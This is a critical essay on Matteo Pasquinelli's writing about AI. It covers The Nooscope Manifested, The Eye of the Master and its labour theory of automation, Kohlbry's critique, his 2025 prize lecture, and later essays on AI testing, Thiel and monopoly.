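Pasquinelli's best-known essay from Karlsruhe is a large diagram with a commentary. He made it with Joler, whose Share Lab is in Novi Sad, Serbia. It came out three times, which causes confusion about its date. *AI & Society* received the text on 27 March 2020, and Pasquinelli and Joler put it on their own website on 1 May. The journal accepted it in October, published it online on 21 November 2020 and assigned it to a 2021 volume. A slightly revised version appeared in *Interface Critique*, also in 2021. The argument therefore dates from the spring of 2020, before ChatGPT and the essay on Hayek.

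The invented word "nooscope" means an instrument for looking at knowledge. In *The Nooscope Manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2021) take the comparison with optical instruments from Leibniz, who hoped for a universal numerical language that would help the mind more than telescopes help the eye. They apply it to three parts of machine learning. The training data are the object being observed, which gives off light. The learning algorithm compresses that light, and the finished statistical model is the lens that projects it back onto the world. They also follow the instrument's flaws from one part to the next.

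Distortion begins with inequalities that already exist in society (historical bias). People then add dataset bias when they choose, format and label the data. Pasquinelli and Joler use ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, as their example. Its makers downloaded the images from the web and paid anonymous workers a few cents per task to label them with categories from an existing dictionary. One category for pictures of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person".

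Algorithmic bias comes last, when the algorithm amplifies the other two biases, and the essay attributes it mainly to compression. ImageNet takes up about 150 gigabytes, while Inception v3, a Google model trained on it, takes up 92 megabytes, roughly one part in 1,600. The essay treats this ratio as a partial measure of how much the model distorts. The measure is rough at best, because the model only has to name what is in a picture, and most of the detail in a photograph is irrelevant to that.

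A trained model can also fail by fitting its data too closely, so that it misses near matches, or too loosely, so that it finds no useful pattern. The essay focuses most on "the undetection of the new". A classifier can only sort things into categories it has learned, which is dangerous when an unfamiliar object appears in front of a self-driving car. Pasquinelli and Joler extend this to art and conclude that machine learning can improvise only within its training data. Their evidence comes from image models of the 2010s. One had learned to picture dumbbells with a human arm always attached, and another, used on medical scans, added tumours that were not there. These cases reveal faults in those systems but don't establish what later, very different ones can produce.

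The medical example also strains the optical comparison, because the generator, unlike a telescope, can invent what it shows. The media scholar Fabian Offert, later a partner in AI Forensics, remarks in the essay that with such a generator "we are actually seeing into a GAN" (the type of network involved) and not through it.

The essay's economic claim is that companies practise "knowledge extractivism". Extractivism usually refers to economies that depend on taking raw materials out of the ground. Pasquinelli and Joler use it for companies that take what people have written, photographed and done online and turn it into models the public can't inspect or negotiate over. They point out that pictures shared under Creative Commons licences became training material for face recognition, which Lessig could not have predicted in the early 2000s. This is a much better case against free culture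 than anything in *Animal Spirits*, because it specifies the material, the users and the harm.

They are also more specific about sabotage. The artist Adam Harvey, who later joined KIM, designed a textile that makes face-detection software detect faces where there are none. Other researchers altered a picture of a turtle so that a neural network classified it as a rifle. Pasquinelli and Joler call such an adversarial example "the sabot in the age of AI", after the wooden shoes that, according to legend, workers used to break machines.

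Near the end they state that "the origin of machine intelligence is the division of labour", which would become the thesis of Pasquinelli's book. They support this with two claims. The first is that paid workers label data and check results, and ImageNet is good evidence of that. The second is that every dataset records human work, even if nobody was paid to make it, as pictures of roads record what drivers have to notice. This claim uses the broad sense of labour from the Alquati essay. Because they explicitly include social, cultural and scientific activity in it, hardly any dataset could count against the claim. Their forecast for jobs is weaker. They reason that a 1 per cent error rate in image recognition would make roughly 99 per cent of routine visual work replaceable, but an error rate on test pictures doesn't measure how much of a job a machine could do. An airport guard, for example,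 has to decide what to do about a suspicious bag as well as recognise it.

### His own account

In two interviews from 2024, Pasquinelli discussed the origins of AI and, briefly, of his book. He told Anderson (2024), in *What is AI?*, that AI grew out of the surplus of information on the digital networks of the 1990s, which began with democratic hopes but soon came under the control of monopolies such as Google and Amazon. His essays followed the same sequence, from free culture to Google to machine learning. He also explained how companies built a new form of automation from the traces that taxi drivers' phones left in data centres. Without using the term, he was describing what Alquati called valorising information.

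The other interviewer, Paolo Caffoni, had been an assistant to Pasquinelli's chair in Karlsruhe. According to the introduction to their interview, *Models of Hand and Head*, Pasquinelli did most of the research for the book during his Karlsruhe years. His publications support this for neural networks, Marx and Hayek. But he was using Alquati's work by 2011 and writing about machine learning by 2016, and the book had a publisher and most of its title by the end of 2017. He arrived in Karlsruhe with much of the theory and did the historical research there. He also told Caffoni about a more personal starting point. The truck driver at the beginning of the book, whose work he presents as intellectual, was his father.

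PageRank, Alquati and accelerationism don't come up in either interview. Neither interviewer asked about his earlier work, so it means little that he didn't mention Alquati, and Pasquinelli (2024), in *Theories of Automation*, still cites the Olivetti study for academic readers. His move from rent to labour is harder to trace. In 2009 he asked who collects the money from a machine that runs on other people's knowledge, and by 2020 he was asking how the machine got its design. The two answers are compatible, but he doesn't explain in either interview why the second question replaced the first.

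## The Eye of the Master, its critics and his later views on AI

In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) sets out in full his explanation of how AI got its design, which he calls the labour theory of automation. In this theory, people first divide a job into simple steps and coordinate them, and engineers then build a machine that imitates the arrangement. He finds versions of the theory in Adam Smith, Charles Babbage and Marx. Because the theory is a claim about causes, he has to show which way of working the designers of each machine imitated.

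### Drivers and human computers

The book opens with the example of a truck driver, the job of Pasquinelli's father. People usually class driving as manual work, yet it took much longer to automate than many engineers expected, because a driver must constantly interpret what others on the road are doing. In *The Social Dialectics of AI*, Omodeo connects the example with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's remark that all human beings are intellectuals. The example is a good argument against ranking mental work above manual work, but it is weaker evidence for the book's theory, because a driver does the whole job alone and so there is no division of labour for a machine to copy.

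Babbage's work is much better evidence. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony applied Smith's division of labour to calculating enormous tables of logarithms. He used the method of differences, which replaces multiplication with addition. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7. Each gap is 2 larger than the last, so the next gap is 9 and the next square is 16 plus 9, or 25. Formulas built from powers such as squares can closely match a logarithm over a short range. Once mathematicians had worked out the starting values, most of Prony's staff only had to add and subtract, and Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do this arithmetic. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) concludes that computation began as "the automation of the division of mental labour".

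Babbage also noticed that an employer who divides a job can pay for exactly the skill each part needs. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and only two require a craftsman at £30 an hour, while someone at £10 an hour can do the rest. The job costs £300 if the craftsman does all of it and £140 if it is divided. Dividing work is therefore also a way to measure and price it. Pasquinelli infers that a machine built on such a division contains a ranking of people by skill.

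Babbage published these ideas himself in 1832, so this part of the history doesn't rely on a resemblance seen only in hindsight. The link to present-day AI is less direct. Pasquinelli cites Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who acknowledged in 1958 that labour management had influenced their field. But they were pioneers of symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules of reasoning, and today's systems come from the rival approach, connectionism.

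### The Perceptron and the IQ test

Pasquinelli's main evidence on connectionism is Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957. Its camera had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. These sent signals through a layer of association units to response units, which sorted the image into one of two classes. The machine learned by adjusting its connections after mistakes.

Pasquinelli argues that the Perceptron resembled a brain only superficially, and that Rosenblatt, a psychologist, took his mathematics from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. A psychologist who gives someone ten tests can treat the scores as a point in a ten-dimensional space and look for patterns among many such points. Rosenblatt treated an image in roughly the same way, as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and had the machine look for a boundary between two groups of points.

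The IQ test, the best-known product of psychometrics, connects the field to work. In *La vita non è un test di Turing*, Pasquinelli quotes the American psychologist Lewis Terman, who in 1919 assigned people with an IQ of 75 or below to unskilled labour and most of those between 75 and 85 to semi-skilled labour. But sorting workers is different from dividing up a job. The Difference Engine copied steps that people already carried out, while the Perceptron has no comparable link to a workplace.

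Ideas about the brain also mattered more than the book's main claim allows. In *Machine, organism and language*, Pasquinelli (2026) writes that the idea of the brain as a self-organising system influenced Rosenblatt, who tried to build in the rule from neuroscience that neurons that fire together strengthen their connection. In the book, Pasquinelli partly answers this point by arguing that McCulloch and Pitts had based their artificial neuron on electrical circuits, so researchers who thought they were copying nature were partly copying machines. Brain research seems to have supplied much of the aim, and statistics much of the method.

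In an interview with his and Caffoni's Karlsruhe journal, Pasquinelli called the book a "pre-history" of AI that stops in the 1960s. It mainly follows image-recognition systems, and he thought language models had "directly evolved" from them. This is doubtful, because current language models use the Transformer, an architecture that engineers designed in 2017 for translation.

To extend the theory to current AI, Pasquinelli relies on a more general idea, which he calls "the automation of automation". Babbage had to study how people divided a task before he could design a machine for it. A learning algorithm finds the pattern in records of what people have done, so nobody has to analyse the work first. The idea explains well why one kind of program can take over so many different tasks, and it doesn't require the program's architecture to resemble a division of labour.

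### Reception and a quarrel

*The Eye of the Master* won the Deutscher Memorial Prize for 2024, which is good evidence of its standing among Marxist scholars but doesn't show how computer scientists regard it. Pasquinelli's page for the book lists nearly thirty reviews, in publications as different as *New Left Review*, *The New York Review of Books* and the history journal *Technology and Culture*. The list also includes a letter from an editor at Verso, the book's publisher. Ca' Foscari University records translations into German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, French and Polish.

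The endorsements are weaker evidence, because publishers seek them from sympathetic readers. Simon Schaffer, a Cambridge historian of science, praised Pasquinelli's "patient and clever work", but Schaffer's 1994 essay on Babbage is one of the book's sources. The other endorsements came from the political theorist Sandro Mezzadra and from Jürgen Renn, a historian of science whose approach Pasquinelli follows. Omodeo's long, favourable review in *Monthly Review*, an American socialist magazine, is not independent either. Omodeo is professor of historical epistemology at Ca' Foscari, and Pasquinelli later thanked him for comments on the prize lecture.

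The criticism Pasquinelli answered came from Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, published in *Critical Inquiry*. Kohlbry observed that, despite the subtitle, Pasquinelli had written a history of ideas more than a history of workers, but said he did not want to fault the book for failing to fit a fixed notion of social history. His more serious objection concerned the second half, where Pasquinelli turns from workplaces to theories of brains and markets and grants that AI takes its form from artificial neural networks. Kohlbry found the account of the Perceptron interesting but concluded that it did "not concretely explain" how relations between workers and employers drive technology. He named Kate Crawford and Lilly Irani as scholars who had shown how the management of workers and algorithms developed together.

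Pasquinelli replied two weeks later on the e-flux website with *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*. He accused Kohlbry of a "blatant political reversal" of the book's purpose and attributed it to a dispute between two kinds of Marxist theory. Value-form theorists start from exchange. They think that money and commodities give capitalist society its basic structure, and some find the same structure in language and computing. Labour-form theorists start from production and how people cooperate in it. Pasquinelli placed Kohlbry in the first group, citing an article in which Kohlbry had compared signs with commodities, but added that the two theories can hardly be separated.

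Pasquinelli also made the sound point that a similarity may suggest a hypothesis but can't establish a thesis. The philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel had argued that abstract thought arose in Greece together with coined money, because the two have a similar form. In the 1930s, Franz Borkenau had traced mechanical science directly to the division of labour, and Grossmann objected that Borkenau had skipped the step in between.

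By that standard, Kohlbry's main objection still holds. Pasquinelli never mentions the Perceptron in the reply, and the resemblance between a neural network and a cooperating society is just this kind of similarity. He spends much of the reply on the missing voices of workers, and partly concedes that point by calling the book "socio-technical" history. To meet the main objection, he would need evidence of a link, for example that Rosenblatt drew on how the military organised people who read aerial photographs.

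### Four kinds of theory

Pasquinelli gave his prize lecture at SOAS, University of London, on 7 November 2025 and dedicated the text to Virno, who died that day. In the lecture, he defines a theory of automation as a causal account of why machines take one form rather than another, and sorts existing theories into four groups.

| Group | What explains the machine | Example he gives |
|---|---|---|
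| Standpoint | Conflict between social groups | Marx on machines as weapons against strikes |
| Labour | How people already divide the work | Babbage's calculating engines |
| Metric | How people measure the work | Better clocks, after European towns began to organise work by the hour |
| Value | What increases profit | Mill owners who chose steam over water power to control urban workers |

He says that in the book he "focused mostly on the labour theory" and that he now wants to combine all four. The metric theory, which holds that techniques for measuring workers suggest designs for new machines, particularly improves his case, although he doesn't present it as an answer to Kohlbry. It fits the path from the IQ test to the Perceptron, and his argument no longer requires the Perceptron to copy a division of labour. But a theory with four causes is harder to refute. Pasquinelli also sets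 aside the state and the army for reasons of space. This is a large gap in a history of AI, since he notes elsewhere that the US Army paid for conferences on self-organisation that gave momentum to neural networks.

In the lecture, Pasquinelli returns to rent, the subject of his work on Google. Ricardo had explained that the owner of a more fertile field earns more than the owner of a poor one for the same effort. Pasquinelli thinks AI companies earn a similar "differential" rent from the collective knowledge they have gathered and can process. They charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or produces, so workers who need AI pay to automate part of their own jobs. In his account, the knowledge that shapes the machine is also what its owner charges for, which connects two questions he had asked at different times.

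He then uses Marx's formula for the rate of profit, which divides surplus value by the total spent on machinery, materials and wages. If a firm spends 100 on machinery and materials and 50 on wages, and gains 50 in surplus value, the rate is 50/150, or 33 per cent. If it automates and the figures become 150, 25 and 25, the rate falls to 14 per cent. Pasquinelli mistakenly says this is "also the rate of labour exploitation". For Marx, the rate of exploitation is surplus value divided by wages alone, and in this example it stays at 100 per cent while the rate of profit falls.

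Following the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, Pasquinelli describes long cycles rather than a continuous fall in profit. In each cycle, workers' resistance raises the cost of labour, employers respond with new machines, and the machines displace people into new jobs. He believes the "social order of AI" has already begun to decline.

### AI as a test of people

In his 2024 essay for the Italian magazine *MicroMega*, Pasquinelli argues that engineers seem to be testing AI, but AI is really becoming a test of people. The magazine *Electra* published an English version, *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, in 2026, which shows that he kept this view but not that he developed it.

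His main example is a 2023 study in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared GPT models with 15-year-olds on questions from its international school tests. He thinks such comparisons will divide pupils by whether a machine can replace their skills. He also blames the exams, because an anonymous examiner who marks standard answers already assesses pupils much as a judge in the Turing test assesses a machine. He expects AI's success in written exams to push schools back towards in-person assessment, and he wants them to teach cooperative and critical thinking.

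The OECD's comparison only partly supports him, because the officials measured a machine with a test designed for people. A better test of his claim would be whether employers set pay or choose staff by comparing workers with AI, but he gives no examples of this. He does make a testable forecast that AI will probably lower the position of the middle class more than the working class, because office work is easier to automate than care or manual work.

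### Monopoly and Silicon Valley

In *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026) examine Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. In September 2025, Thiel gave private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. He drew on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis. Schmitt was interested in the *katechon*, a biblical force that holds back the Antichrist, and applied the idea to statesmen who had slowed the advance of communism.

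Cesarale and Pasquinelli argue that Thiel uses the Antichrist as a name for whatever restrains American technology companies, above all China. They regard his theology as marketing for private intelligence firms, since Palantir depends on government contracts and access to public data. They rely mainly on a paper he gave in 2004 and an interview from 2022, and write that there is "no need" to recover the content of his San Francisco lectures. Their evidence is therefore better for his long-standing interests than for what he said in those lectures.

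Cesarale and Pasquinelli also note that Chinese companies give away models such as DeepSeek, which complicates the theory of monopoly because it should reduce the rent that American companies can charge. They reply that these companies keep their training data secret, and that the data matter most. Yet a customer who can run a good model without paying its maker doesn't need the data. Cesarale and Pasquinelli predict that the data-centre economy will collapse mainly because gig workers and the people who label data will stop accepting their conditions, but they don't explain how such scattered workers would organise.

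### What AI can do, and what he leaves out

Pasquinelli calls the idea that AI could become autonomous "pure fantasy". In the *MicroMega* essay he also denies that AI is a superintelligence. In a footnote he classes *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more capable than people, as "techno-apocalyptic" speculation, but he doesn't discuss Bostrom's argument.

The labour theory can't settle this question, because the origin of a machine's design doesn't limit what the machine can do. A calculator that imitates clerks can still outperform every clerk. If AI can learn any kind of work from records of it, as "the automation of automation" suggests, then it can learn to do AI research, which is where many people who expect superintelligence start their argument.

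Pasquinelli also argues that AI is limited because it mechanises the "average intelligence" of a society, but this misdescribes how language models work. A model predicts what follows in a given context, so it continues the opening of a medical paper as a specialist would. Developers also reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, rather than for answering like the average person. An average of what people know would not be enough to reach the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest school pupils, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached it in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems.

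Pasquinelli also said in the lecture that language models were "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse, the decline that can follow when developers train models on text from other models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. But developers can keep older human writing and filter new training data, and Pasquinelli gives no measurements of a commercial model getting worse. In June 2026 he and Cesarale wrote that companies such as OpenAI "appear to be at a standstill" and pointed to their large budget deficits, though a company can lose money while its models keep improving.

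Cesarale and Pasquinelli also warn of a financial bubble, partly because they see no sign that AI is raising productivity. They support this with a 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, which is too old to be evidence of AI's effects in 2026. Pasquinelli cites an even older source, a 1986 remark by the Italian writer Umberto Eco, as evidence that language models struggle with new poetic metaphors.

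He has written little about AI safety, extinction risk or regulation. The e-flux essay mentions AI regulation only as something Thiel attacks. He comes closest to discussing a policy in the *MicroMega* essay, where he doubts that reducing bias would be enough, because even a model that treated every group fairly would still rank people by skill. In the interview with Anderson, he asked for a new culture of AI that would make the social relations behind it visible. In the lecture, he adds that under a different economy machines could be designed to pay workers fairly, make useful goods and save resources, but he doesn't say which institutions would bring this about.
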